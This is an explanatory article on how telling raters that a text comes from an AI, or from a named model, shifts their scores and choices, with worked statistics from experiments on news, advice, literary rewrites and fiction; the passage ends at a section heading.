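# How Telling Raters That a Text Is by AI, or by Which Model, Changes Their Ratings

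## Ratings, labels and why the source of a text matters

People who judge a piece of writing usually know, or think they know, who wrote it, and this can change their judgement. Until recently, the author was nearly always a person. Now that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also write, researchers run experiments in which they tell readers that an AI wrote a story, a news report or a message and ask them to rate it. Sometimes the researchers say this about a text that a person wrote.

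A *rater* is anyone who scores a text or chooses between texts, such as a paid annotator, a study participant or an ordinary user clicking a thumbs-up. A *label* is any information, true or false, that the rater gets about who or what wrote the text. The *label effect* is any change in the rating caused by changing the label while keeping the text the same. The *text effect* is any change caused by replacing a human-written text with an AI-written one under the same label. Outside experiments, the label and the text usually change together. If readers like a magazine less once it starts running articles marked as AI-written, the articles may be worse, the mark may be putting readers off, or both.

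### Scores and choices

Suppose a patient writes to a clinic on a Friday evening, frightened by a blood test that shows raised potassium. The doctor is away until Monday, but the patient gets a reply: "I can see why that result scared you. A high reading often comes from the way the sample was handled, so we would like to repeat the test. If you feel weak or your heartbeat is irregular, go to the emergency department tonight."

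To find out how good this reply is, a researcher can ask raters to score it, say for empathy on a scale from 1 to 5. Or the researcher can show them a second reply alongside it, perhaps a brisker one that gives only the out-of-hours phone number, and ask which is better.

Scores suit experiments on labels because each text gets its own number. An experimenter can tell half the raters that a nurse wrote a reply and the other half that an AI did, then compare the averages. But a score of 4 has no fixed meaning. Another person might give the same text a 3, and the same person may grow stricter with time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured this growing strictness on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and then vote for one answer, call a tie or declare both bad. The study used 1,260,967 votes on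 pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" verdicts on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Visitors had raised their standard for an acceptable answer without changing their minds about which answer was better.

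The builders of Chatbot Arena asked people to choose between two responses for a more practical reason. According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), it is hard to get tens of thousands of strangers to apply one grading rubric, whereas anyone can pick the better response. By January 2024, some 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes.

Records of this kind are *preference data*, a term that also covers approval of a single response, such as a thumbs-up. Their two main uses are ranking models on leaderboards and training a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which responses people will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The records don't include the reasons for people's choices, so if people chose the first reply to the patient partly because they saw a famous model's name above it, that label effect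 can influence both the rankings and the chatbot's training.

### What a label can say

The simplest labels are "AI-generated" and "human-written", the second often given as a journalist's or poet's byline. Many experiments compare the two. Others compare an AI label with no label, and when the AI label is true, the difference in ratings is the *disclosure effect*. This effect can differ from the gap between AI and human labels, because readers who get no label still form a belief about the author. Researchers call the reader's belief, with or without a label, *believed authorship*. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers and found reviewers accusing books of AI authorship in every category he sampled, including gardening.

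The label "written with AI help" falls between the human and AI labels and can cover anything from a spelling check to a full draft. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found that people rated messages lower both when AI had written them and when it had only assisted. In the experiment behind *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), participants were instead told that a specific percentage of the text "was generated or edited by AI".

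A label may also identify a model by its product name, version, price tier or the country of the company behind it. A change in ratings caused by such a label is a *named-model effect*. Experimenters do not always separate this from the effect of the word "AI". In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) ended a news article with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". Readers trusted the labelled article somewhat less, but because the label mentioned both ChatGPT and AI, they may have been reacting to either.

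### How large is the difference?

Wang and colleagues put their effect at 0.163 points on a 5-point scale, or 4.1% of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top. That is easy to picture and hard to compare with a study that used a 10-point scale. Researchers get round this with *Cohen's d*, which divides the difference between two average ratings by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average:

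d = (average under label A − average under label B) / pooled standard deviation

Suppose the reply to the patient averages 3.9 when raters think a nurse wrote it and 3.6 when they think an AI did, and ratings in both groups have a standard deviation of 1. Then d is 0.3. By a common convention, values below 0.2 are very small, 0.2 to 0.5 small, 0.5 to 0.8 medium and anything above that large or more. A small effect leaves the groups mostly overlapping. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a rating drawn at random from the favoured group beats one from the other group about 56 times in 100. The sign depends on which average the researcher puts first. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, report an average of −0.21 across 440 effects from two decades of experiments on consumers and AI, and the minus sign means that people responded worse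 to the AI. (Their pool takes in robots and investment algorithms as well as texts.)

Differences in votes and other yes-or-no judgements are usually measured in *percentage points*, the difference between two percentages. In fourteen pairs of models that Chen and colleagues could follow closely, "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. That is a rise of 7.8 percentage points. It is also a relative increase of about 50 percent, which sounds more dramatic.

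An influence that moves an evenly split vote by many percentage points will barely move a vote that was already lopsided. *Log-odds* account for this. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 60% chance has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 0.41. An even split has log-odds of zero, so adding 0.41 takes it to 60%, a gain of ten points. Adding 0.41 to the log-odds of a response that already wins 90% of its votes takes it only to about 93%.

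The *Bradley-Terry model*, which statisticians use to turn choices into rankings, works on this scale. It gives each item a single number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

probability that raters choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where e is about 2.718. The log-odds of A winning are simply a − b. Equal strengths give 50%, and a lead of 0.41 gives 60%. To build a leaderboard, a statistician runs the formula backwards, looking for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. A pair of models can then get a predicted result even if they have never met. Reward models commonly rest on the same formula, with a score for each response in place of a strength for each model.

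Leaderboards often print the strengths on the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1 (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026). In the first table in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the site's launch post, the top model had 1169 points and the runner-up 1082, a gap of 87 points, which implies that the leader should win about 62% of their meetings. The formula doesn't record why people voted as they did. If voters had seen the models' names, any votes that a name attracted would have counted toward that model's strength along with the votes cast for its answers.

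The size of an effect also depends on whether each person sees one version or several. In a *between-subjects* experiment, each person sees only one. Wang and colleagues randomly split 3,861 British adults into eight groups, four of which saw the AI label, and compared the groups. In a *within-subjects* experiment, each person rates under more than one label. The participants in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts* rated a text, learned how much of it came from AI, and answered the same questions again. This design compares each person's ratings with one another, so differences between strict and lenient raters drop out and the researcher needs fewer people. But participants can see what has changed and may work out what the researcher is looking for. Among the 440 effects in the consumer research, the average was −0.38 in within-subjects studies and −0.19 in between-subjects ones. The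 studies differed in other ways too, so the design may not explain the whole gap, but comparisons between the two kinds of study need to allow for it.

### From *Pravda* to ChatGPT

Researchers were testing how a text's apparent source affects readers long before AI. In the best-known early experiment, Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students articles on four disputed topics and varied only the name at the end. For example, an article on whether an atomic submarine could yet be built was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students considered trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% did. The students judged identical articles less fair or less justified under the distrusted name in 14 of 16 comparisons. Their opinions moved toward the article's position in a net 23.0%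 of cases with a trusted source and 6.6% with a distrusted one, though they learned the facts equally well either way. The main analysis includes only the 61 students who attended all three sessions, but researchers on AI labels still use the same basic design, in which they attribute identical text to different sources.

By the mid-2010s publishers were using software to turn match statistics and company accounts into short news reports, and communication researchers wanted to know whether readers minded. Two small studies from 2014 found that it made little difference to readers. *Readers' perception of computer-generated news* (Graefe, Haim and colleagues, 2016) then varied the real author and the declared author separately. Each of 986 German participants read a football report and a stock-market report, one declared as a journalist's work and the other as an algorithm's, while the true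 author of each was assigned at random. Readers always rated an article a little higher when the byline named a journalist, whoever had written it. The text itself affected ratings more than the byline did, and readers found the computer's articles more credible but duller to read.

Graefe and Bohlken (2020), in *Automated Journalism*, pooled 12 such experiments with 4,473 people. Positive values favour human authorship.

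| What readers rated | Label effect (d) | Text effect, no byline (d) | True bylines, both effects mixed (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Quality | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Readability | 1.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 |

The last column shows why the separation matters. With honest bylines, the computer's articles were rated higher on credibility and quality, even though a human byline by itself raised both ratings. Those comparisons used different articles, and some of the computer's may have been better. The size of the readability effects is hard to believe. On a 5-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, a d of 3.8 would put the two averages almost at opposite ends, which is unlikely for routine sports and finance reports. Graefe and colleagues had also described the label effects in their own large study, including those on readability, as small. The direction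 of the effects is plausible, but their sizes should not be relied on. Later reviews of the news experiments found more modest effects. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (Wang and Huang, 2024) found a small loss of credibility across 30 experiments and no overall effect on other evaluations of the news. Kim, Lee and Park (2026) pooled 31 studies and also found a small loss of credibility.

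After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, research expanded from template-based reports of football scores to nearly anything a person might write. The early results conflicted, sometimes even when they came from the same researchers. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, an early study from this period, reported that disclosing AI authorship made no meaningful difference to ratings of short stories. After many more experiments, the same three researchers concluded in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) that readers consistently rate creative writing lower when they believe an AI wrote it or helped, and that none of the remedies they tried removed the penalty. The penalty is not large, with an average drop of 6.2% according to the University of Michigan's press summary, *Lit bots beware*. *Know Your Author* (2026), another experiment on short fiction,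 found no reliable difference between stories labelled AI, labelled human and not labelled at all, partly because the ratings of readers with different attitudes to AI moved in opposite directions, but its sample was too small to rule out a slight penalty. Zehnle and colleagues found that resistance to AI has shrunk over the years, most clearly in judgements of competence and performance, so the date of a study may matter as well as its subject.

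Anyone who collects ratings has to decide whether to hide the source. Hiding it removes the label's influence, but the worried patient may well know that the clinic uses an AI, and the ratings of someone who doesn't know may not predict how that patient will take the reply. Anyone who uses existing ratings has a harder problem, because raters often knew which system they were judging, and those same ratings can't be collected again with the names hidden. Whoever uses them to rank or train models must decide how much the names affected the ratings, and whether the records contain enough information to correct for it.

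## Separating the effect of the label from the effect of the text

Suppose the clinic has two replies to the patient with the frightening blood test, one by a nurse and one by an AI. It can send either reply with a note crediting a nurse, a note crediting an AI, or no note. That makes six combinations, and patients may rate each differently. What an experiment measures depends on which of the six it compares.

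### What each comparison estimates

Write Y(text, label) for the average rating that raters give a text under a label. Y(AI text, human label), for example, is the average for an AI-written reply when the experimenter tells raters that a person wrote it. For AI and human labels, the effects are:

label effect = Y(text, AI label) − Y(text, human label)

text effect = Y(AI text, label) − Y(human text, label)

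disclosure effect = Y(AI text, AI label) − Y(AI text, no label)

A negative label effect means that raters score the same text lower when told that an AI wrote it. An experimenter can also measure the text effect by comparing ratings of two unlabeled texts.

In a between-subjects experiment, random assignment makes the groups of raters alike, on average, in strictness, taste and attitude to AI. If their ratings then differ by more than chance would produce, the label is the likely cause.

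Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, filled all six cells. They used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half by people and half by GPT-4, and each participant rated five of them under one label. On a 5-point scale, the averages for overall quality in their first experiment were:

| | Human label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
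| Human-written advice | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| AI-written advice | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

Differences along a row come from the label, which changes the rating by −0.22 for the AI-written advice and −0.12 for the human-written advice. Differences down a column come from the text and favour the AI by 0.49, 0.48 and 0.39. The disclosure effect is 3.91 − 4.08, or −0.17. The text effect is far larger than chance would produce, but the label effect missed the strict significance threshold that Festor and colleagues had set. The label figures are therefore uncertain, though they illustrate the arithmetic.

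Now suppose the researchers had run only the *true-label condition*, in which raters learn the actual source. They would have compared AI-written advice labelled as AI (3.91) with human-written advice labelled as human (3.64) and found a lead of 0.27 for the AI. Both the text and the label differ between those two cells, and the lead is the sum of two effects:

Y(AI text, AI label) − Y(human text, human label)

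= [Y(AI text, AI label) − Y(AI text, human label)] + [Y(AI text, human label) − Y(human text, human label)]

= −0.22 + 0.49 = 0.27

We can't tell from the 0.27 alone whether raters slightly preferred the AI's advice and ignored the label, or strongly preferred the advice and disliked the label. If the AI's texts had been better by only 0.22, the ratings would have tied under honest labels, and a careless reader might have concluded that neither the text nor the label mattered.

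A *swapped-label condition*, in which raters are told the wrong source, separates the two effects. In the table, AI-written advice labelled as human scores 0.61 higher than human-written advice labelled as AI (4.13 vs. 3.52). Swapping the labels reverses the label effect but leaves the text effect unchanged. The average of this gap and the gap under correct labels, 0.44, therefore estimates the text effect, and half the difference between them, 0.17, estimates the size of the label effect. Both figures are averages over the rows or columns of the table, so they can't show whether a label lowers ratings of one kind of text more than the other.

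The measured effect of the text applies only to the texts in the experiment. Festor and colleagues used the 50 pieces from each source that earlier readers had judged most human-sounding, and a different selection, model or prompt could produce a different gap. The label effect depends less on these choices because each text is compared with itself under different labels.

### Queneau against GPT-4

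The same logic applies when raters choose between two texts. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used 30 exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that retells one anecdote about a quarrel on a bus in 99 styles. For each exercise, they gave GPT-4 the plainest version of the anecdote and a one-line instruction such as "Rewrite the story as a science fiction version". This produced 30 pairs of passages, one by Queneau and one by GPT-4, with the same plot and target style.

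The 556 participants each judged five pairs, choosing the passage that better matched the style. Chance decided which of three conditions a person entered. The 186 people in the *blind condition* saw passages marked only A and B, and nothing in their instructions mentioned AI. Another 185 saw true labels, and 185 saw the same labels swapped. People chose GPT-4's passage in these shares of cases:

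| Condition | GPT-4's passage chosen | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 47.8% | 44.6–51.0% |
| Blind | 55.3% | 52.1–58.5% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 58.4–64.6% |

An experiment with only true labels would have found a near-even split between GPT-4's passages and those by Queneau and Wright. The other two conditions show that people slightly preferred GPT-4's passages and that the true labels cancelled this preference. GPT-4 used a more varied vocabulary in 26 of the 30 pairs, which may have affected which passages people liked. But this difference in vocabulary can't explain why their choices changed between conditions, because every condition used the same pairs. The share of people choosing GPT-4's passages differed by 13.7 percentage points between true and swapped labels. When Haverals and Martin gave the task to 13 language models, the difference was 34.3 points.

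A small model separates the two effects on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of choosing GPT-4's passage = t + λs

Here t is the advantage of GPT-4's texts, λ is the strength of the labels, and s records the condition: −1 for true labels, 0 for blind and +1 for swapped. The labelled conditions give two equations:

t − λ = ln(0.478 / 0.522) = −0.09

t + λ = ln(0.615 / 0.385) = 0.47

Adding the equations and halving gives t ≈ 0.19, and subtracting and halving gives λ ≈ 0.28. Haverals and Martin's confidence interval for the swing implies a range for λ of about 0.19 to 0.37. If raters would split evenly on a pair without labels, a λ of 0.28 means that they choose the passage with the human label about 57% of the time.

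The calculation did not use the blind result, so that result can serve as a check. With s = 0, the model predicts log-odds of 0.19, or 54.7%, close to the actual 55.3%. True and swapped labels therefore moved choices by about the same amount in opposite directions. If people had recognized the false labels and ignored them, the swapped result would have stayed close to the blind one.

But this check is weak, because the model uses two numbers, t and λ, to describe three results, which leaves only one result to test it. Given the group sizes, any blind result between about 51% and 59% would have been compatible with the model.

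The fit also averages over 30 very different pairs. Blind raters chose GPT-4's passage 3.3% of the time for the style "Hesitation" and 87.1% of the time for "Logical analysis". In five of the 30 styles, people chose GPT-4's passage less often when it was labeled human than when it was labeled AI. The largest reversal was for the lipogram, which bans the letter "e". GPT-4 broke the rule nine times, and people chose its version 38.7% of the time with true labels and 18.2% with swapped ones. Haverals and Martin suggest that people applied the rule regardless of the label. Yet 46.7% of blind raters chose the version that broke it, and with only about 30 people per condition, the reversal may be chance. Averaging also makes λ look slightly too small. A given shift in log-odds changes the percentages little when raters already strongly prefer one passage, so if the labels had the same effect on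 every pair, that effect was somewhat larger than 0.28.

### Labels that differ in prestige

The human label in this experiment read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)", and the AI label read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The human label also names an author and a translator, which suggests a published work of literature, while the AI label names a commercial product and uses the word "generated". λ measures the combined effect of all these differences. It probably overstates the effect of "human" versus "AI" alone, though a reader who admired GPT-4 might have reacted worse to an unnamed AI.

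Knowing the book made little difference, as the swing was 13.4 points among participants who had never come across it. The problem remains, though, because a French name with a translator sounds literary even to someone who has never heard of Queneau.

Haverals and Martin acknowledged the imbalance and repeated the test with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but only on language models. The models still favoured the human label, which Haverals and Martin take as evidence that the category matters and the wording does not. However, the models' swing shrank by about a third, to 23.1 points. People's swing might shrink by more or less than that.

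An experimenter can guard against this by matching the labels. *Know Your Author* credited its stories either to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or to "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing", so that each label gave a name and a speciality. A more informative design varies prestige separately from whether the label names a human or an AI, using four labels: a celebrated author, an unknown author, a leading model and an obscure model. This shows how much a famous name adds to ratings for a person and for a machine.

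### Labels that raters miss or disbelieve

A label can't work on someone who didn't notice it. If a share c of raters notice and accept the label, and the rest rate as if it were absent, then

measured label effect = c × label effect among those who accept it

If the true effect is −0.30 and 70% of raters believe the label, the measured effect would be −0.21. Dividing the measured effect by the acceptance rate, c, recovers the true effect only if the label doesn't affect raters who don't believe it. But it may affect those who notice the label and think it is false. A rater who reads "written by a human" above a text that sounds like a chatbot may feel deceived and lower their rating further.

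Raters are more likely to doubt swapped labels than true ones, because the text itself may show that a swapped label is wrong. If raters believe the true labels but only half believe the swapped ones, the swapped labels will affect their choices too little, and the estimate of λ will be too low.

A null result is much more informative when the study checks whether participants believed the label. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-generated messages about public policies, which were attributed to an expert AI model, attributed to a human policy expert, or left unlabeled. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much people changed their minds, how accurate they judged the message to be, or whether they intended to share it. Disbelief can't explain this,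 because correcting for it would increase any effect by only about 6%.

In many studies, researchers check whether participants remember the label, which tests attention more than belief. In *Know Your Author*, 43 of 300 people could not correctly say who the story was credited to, but 42 of those 43 passed a question about its plot, so they had read the story and missed the byline. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, 288 of 931 participants failed to recall what the instructions had told them about authorship. In the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a person or a robot. This time the label's effect on quality ratings was significant, with averages of 3.91 under the human label and 3.60 under the AI label. The more visible label may explain the change, although the samples also differed.

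Both studies then removed the people who had failed the check. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but removing people afterwards can undo that if one label is easier to forget than another. Festor and colleagues ended their first experiment with 268 people under the AI label, 218 under the human label and 155 with no label. If the groups began at about equal size, the AI group lost roughly one member in seven and the unlabelled group lost half. The people who stayed may have been more attentive or held different views of AI than those removed. The safest practice is to make the label hard to miss and to report results both for everyone assigned to it and for those who passed the check.

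### Ratings before and after disclosure

Some within-subjects experiments collect ratings before and after revealing the source. The change between the two ratings includes the effect of disclosure and of anything else that happened in between. People may read more critically the second time. They may stick to their first rating to look consistent, which would hide a drop in ratings. They may also guess what result the researcher wants and give it. Psychologists call this a *demand effect*, and it could exaggerate a drop.

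In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, researchers recruited participants for a survey on the quality of written messages, then revealed the real purpose before the second round of ratings. This gave participants good reason to guess what the study was testing. The researchers told them that AI had done anywhere from 0% to 100% of the work, though AI had written all the texts, apart from minor corrections.

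Telling people that a text is "0% AI" labels it as human, so the group told 0% is not a neutral control. Many in that group wrote that they now thought more highly of the author's skill or sincerity. Comparing their change in ratings with the change among people told 100% gives a label effect and removes any change that comes simply from rating the text twice. It doesn't remove the demand effect, because people in both groups can guess which way their ratings should move.

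A better control would give some participants an irrelevant fact, such as the length of the text, before the second rating. The researcher could also ask everyone at the end what they thought the study was about. The simplest protection is a between-subjects design like the one Haverals and Martin used.

That design allows a fair comparison within the sample, but the result may not apply to other people. Of Haverals and Martin's participants, 98% had a university degree and 76% regularly read fiction. Wang and colleagues suggest that relying on volunteers from online panels may partly explain why label studies disagree. They used a probability sample of British adults, inviting people at random, so their average is a better guide to the country.

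### A penalty for AI or a bonus for humans?

When raters score text lower with an AI label than with a human label, they might be penalising the AI label, giving a bonus to the human label, or both. A study could, it seems, separate the two by including text with no label. The penalty would be how far ratings fall from no label to the AI label, and the bonus would be how far they rise from no label to the human label.

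For the AI-written advice in the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, the penalty is 0.17 and the bonus 0.05. This looks like a dislike of AI with hardly any extra credit for people. But it rests on the assumption that raters who see no label have no author in mind, and they usually do. Suppose a share q of them take the text for an AI's work, and the rest take it for a person's. If each rates it as they would under the matching label, then

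Y(text, no label) = q × Y(text, AI label) + (1 − q) × Y(text, human label)

and, for an AI-written text,

disclosure effect = (1 − q) × label effect

If everyone assumes a human author, q is zero. The human label then changes nothing, because raters already believed it, and the AI label produces the whole label effect, which looks like a pure penalty. If everyone assumes an AI, q is 1 and the AI label changes nothing, so the same preferences look like a pure bonus. The formula gives the split of 0.17 and 0.05 when a little under a quarter of unlabelled raters suspect AI. A real penalty with a small bonus would give the same split, so we can't tell from the averages which explanation is right.

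Readers' guesses about writing time in *Know Your Author* suggest that those who saw no label tended to assume a human author. The typical guess for how long the story took to write was 148 minutes under the human label, 75 minutes with no label and 6 minutes under the AI label. On a logarithmic scale, the unlabelled figure is about a fifth of the way from the human figure to the AI one.

The ratings of those stories fit the formula less well. On a 7-point scale, they averaged 4.72 under the human label, 4.52 under the AI label and 4.37 with no label, but a mixture of two groups can't average less than both. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. The unlabelled version also had no author line, so it differed from the others in format as well as information. A line such as "Author: Anonymous" would have kept the format constant.

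When raters choose between two labelled texts, we can learn even less about penalties and bonuses from the blind condition. Suppose an AI label lowers the log-odds that people choose a passage by p, and a human label raises them by b. With true labels, GPT-4's passage loses p and Queneau's gains b, so the log-odds of choosing GPT-4's passage are t − p − b. With swapped labels they are t + p + b. The λ of 0.28 is therefore p + b, and the model would predict the same 54.7% for blind raters however that total is split between penalty and bonus. The close match between that prediction and the blind result is not evidence that people penalize AI and reward humans equally.

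The blind result estimates t, the advantage of the text, as long as raters are equally likely to suspect either passage of being by AI. If GPT-4's passages sounded more like AI, some blind raters may have marked them down, which would make the estimate too low. Raters also spent longer on each pair without labels, an average of 116 seconds against about 90 with them. They may have read more closely because they weren't told the author, in which case removing the labels changed how they read as well as what they knew.

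Labelling only one passage in each pair separates p from b only if raters don't assume the other has a human author. Labelling GPT-4's passage as AI and leaving Queneau's unlabelled should give t − p, but raters may infer that a person wrote Queneau's, in which case the result also includes b. The experimenter therefore needs to ask raters who they thought wrote the unlabelled passage, ideally after the last rating, because asking earlier would make them think about AI while rating.

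## Ratings of quality

Some researchers measure quality by asking for one overall score, while others ask whether a paragraph is readable, an argument convincing, or a story creative and enjoyable. These ratings tend to rise and fall together. In the first of the sixteen experiments in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, which used poems, ratings of quality had a correlation of about 0.80 with ratings of creativity and about the same with ratings of enjoyment. Averaging such ratings therefore loses little information, but it makes it hard to tell which aspect of quality a label affects. A few researchers also measure what people do with a text, such as how much of it they rewrite or how much they would pay to finish it.

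### Summaries, answers and abstracts

The largest label effects on practical writing come from Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*. They collected introductions to Wikipedia articles, short summaries of news stories and persuasive essays, all by people. Three language models then rephrased the introductions, summarised the same news stories and argued for the same positions. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a human text and an AI text side by side. They chose the more readable introduction, the summary that gave the most relevant information clearly, or the essay that better supported its argument. Each task had a blind, a true-label and a swapped-label condition, with 1,800 judgements in each. The human-written text won these shares of the choices:

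| Task | Blind | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Without labels, the human and AI texts did nearly equally well. True labels raised the human text's result by 15 or 16 percentage points, and swapped labels lowered it by 17 to 22. The abstract's figure of "over 30%" appears to be a relative increase.

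On the log-odds scale, the strength of the labels (λ in the previous section) was 0.69 for rephrasing, 0.81 for summaries and 0.67 for persuasion. It was 0.28 for the literary passages Haverals and Martin used. If two texts are equally good, a λ of 0.7 means people choose the one with the human label about two-thirds of the time.

The labels were only "Human Generated" and "AI Generated", so a prestigious name can't explain this, but the way the workers approached the job might. Zhu and colleagues accepted anyone whose previous clients had approved more than 80% of their work, and rejected responses that took under 20 seconds. Comparing two similar summaries of a news story is tedious, and a worker in a hurry could use the label as a shortcut or take it as a hint about the expected answer. Nobody has tested this explanation on these tasks, but it is a reason not to assume that an editor or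 a paying customer would react as strongly.

Even in the blind condition, workers were already thinking about AI, because they had to guess which text a person had written before choosing the one they preferred. Their guesses were no better than chance for the introductions and essays, and about 57% correct for the summaries. Guesses and preferences were statistically related, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as bias even without labels. But workers may equally have decided which text was better first, then assumed that a person wrote it.

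In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the effect was much smaller. Its 846 participants chose between a human and an AI answer to popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, such as what started the Second World War. Half could see the source of each answer. The study was closer to an online survey with paid participants than to the field experiment described in its abstract. Both groups preferred the AI answers, which were also longer on average. Seeing the source raised the log-odds of choosing the human answer by 0.109. That would shift an evenly split vote by 2.7 percentage points toward the human answer. The shift here was slightly smaller because the AI answers were already ahead.

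Even this small shift may be due to chance. It counts as statistically significant only because its reported standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is 0.051. The researchers calculated that figure by grouping participants by gender, and the method is unreliable with so few groups. For 3,206 choices split evenly between two conditions, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.07 if every choice is independent. Each person made up to five choices, so the true figure is probably higher. The effect of 0.109 is then at most about one and a half standard errors from zero, short of the usual threshold of two. The same problem affects the study's finding that men and people with programming skills reacted more strongly to the source.

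Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, studied how people edit a text when they know its source. They recruited 297 people with a background in computer science and gave each three abstracts of research papers to improve for an imaginary conference. Some received the published, human-written abstracts, and others received versions GPT-4o had written from the same papers. Within each group, some learned the source and some did not. Three reviewers then judged each edited abstract without knowing its source. To give editors a reason to fix whatever looked wrong, the study offered each a $15 bonus if at least two reviewers accepted a randomly selected one of their abstracts.

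When editors didn't know the source, they changed the human-written abstracts more than the AI-written ones, which they often found more readable. When they knew it, they changed the human-written abstracts less and the AI-written ones about as much, so the difference largely disappeared. The reviewers' decisions did not depend on whether a human or an AI had written the original abstract.

The number of edits is an imperfect measure of perceived quality, because someone may find a researcher's sentences clumsy but leave them alone out of respect. The experiment does show that a label can change how much work people put into a text, though only the human label had this effect.

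### Polishing a draft or writing it

Many texts are written partly by a person and partly by AI, and raters may care how the work was divided. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 407 people wrote a short essay or story. Some worked alone, some had ChatGPT polish their drafts, and some had ChatGPT write the first draft and then directed the revisions. Another 786 people each rated six of the pieces from one to five stars. About half of these raters were told whether and how the writer had used AI.

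Disclosure clearly lowered the ratings of essays and stories when ChatGPT had written the first draft. The effect was weaker when ChatGPT had only polished the text, and ratings didn't change significantly when the writer had worked alone. The writers had some choice about whether to use ChatGPT, so the three kinds of text may differ in other ways, but this doesn't undermine the finding that disclosure lowered ratings.

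Raters who knew about the AI help also often disagreed more about the same piece, so a modest fall in the average can hide a mix of people who don't care about the help and people who care a great deal. Raters who were confident in their own writing marked the AI-assisted work down more. Disclosure can also change the outcome when ratings are used to pick winners. It reduced the share of ChatGPT-drafted pieces at the top of the ranking for essays, but not for stories.

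### Stories and poems

The sixteen experiments in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* provide most of the evidence on creative writing. They ran from March 2023 to June 2024 and used mainly poems and stories by ChatGPT. Participants read a piece credited to either an AI or a person, described as "a poet" in the first experiment and usually as "a participant in a prior study" in later ones. *The authenticity penalty*, a magazine summary for publishers, gives the pooled effect as −0.327 and Cohen's d as 0.24. The −0.327 appears to be in points on the rating scale, which ran from 1 to 7 in the early experiments. The effect is small, but it was significant in 14 of the 16 experiments.

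The series also shows that a single experiment can mislead. In one experiment, with 2,739 people, the penalty on creativity and enjoyment was smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about humans. When the researchers rewrote the stories and repeated the experiment with 3,510 people, that difference disappeared, and stories about animals now seemed to suffer a larger penalty. In another experiment, giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture increased the penalty, but two further attempts found no such effect.

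Most of the earlier texts came from ChatGPT, so the label may only have confirmed a weakness that readers had already noticed. The final experiment tested this with five winning stories from the *Writer's Digest* short story competitions of 2018 to 2022, and found a penalty that poor writing can't explain. Among 1,572 readers, crediting these stories to an AI model lowered their appeal by 0.393 points, and crediting them to a person "using an AI model" lowered it by 0.390.

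The second of those figures seems to conflict with the milder reaction to AI editing that Li and colleagues found. The wording probably explains some of the difference. "Using an AI model" is vague about how much the model did, and readers may assume that it did most of the writing. Li and colleagues told raters specifically that a person had drafted the piece and ChatGPT had polished it.

Other researchers have varied the true author as well as the label. In *Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, 1,498 people each read a story written by a person or by AI. They rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing, but they also gave higher ratings on both measures when they believed a person had written the story. The published version had 1,682 participants. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes*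 (2026), AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Those differences come from the text itself, while labeling a story as AI-written lowered its ratings.

### Readers who mark a story down but still want the ending

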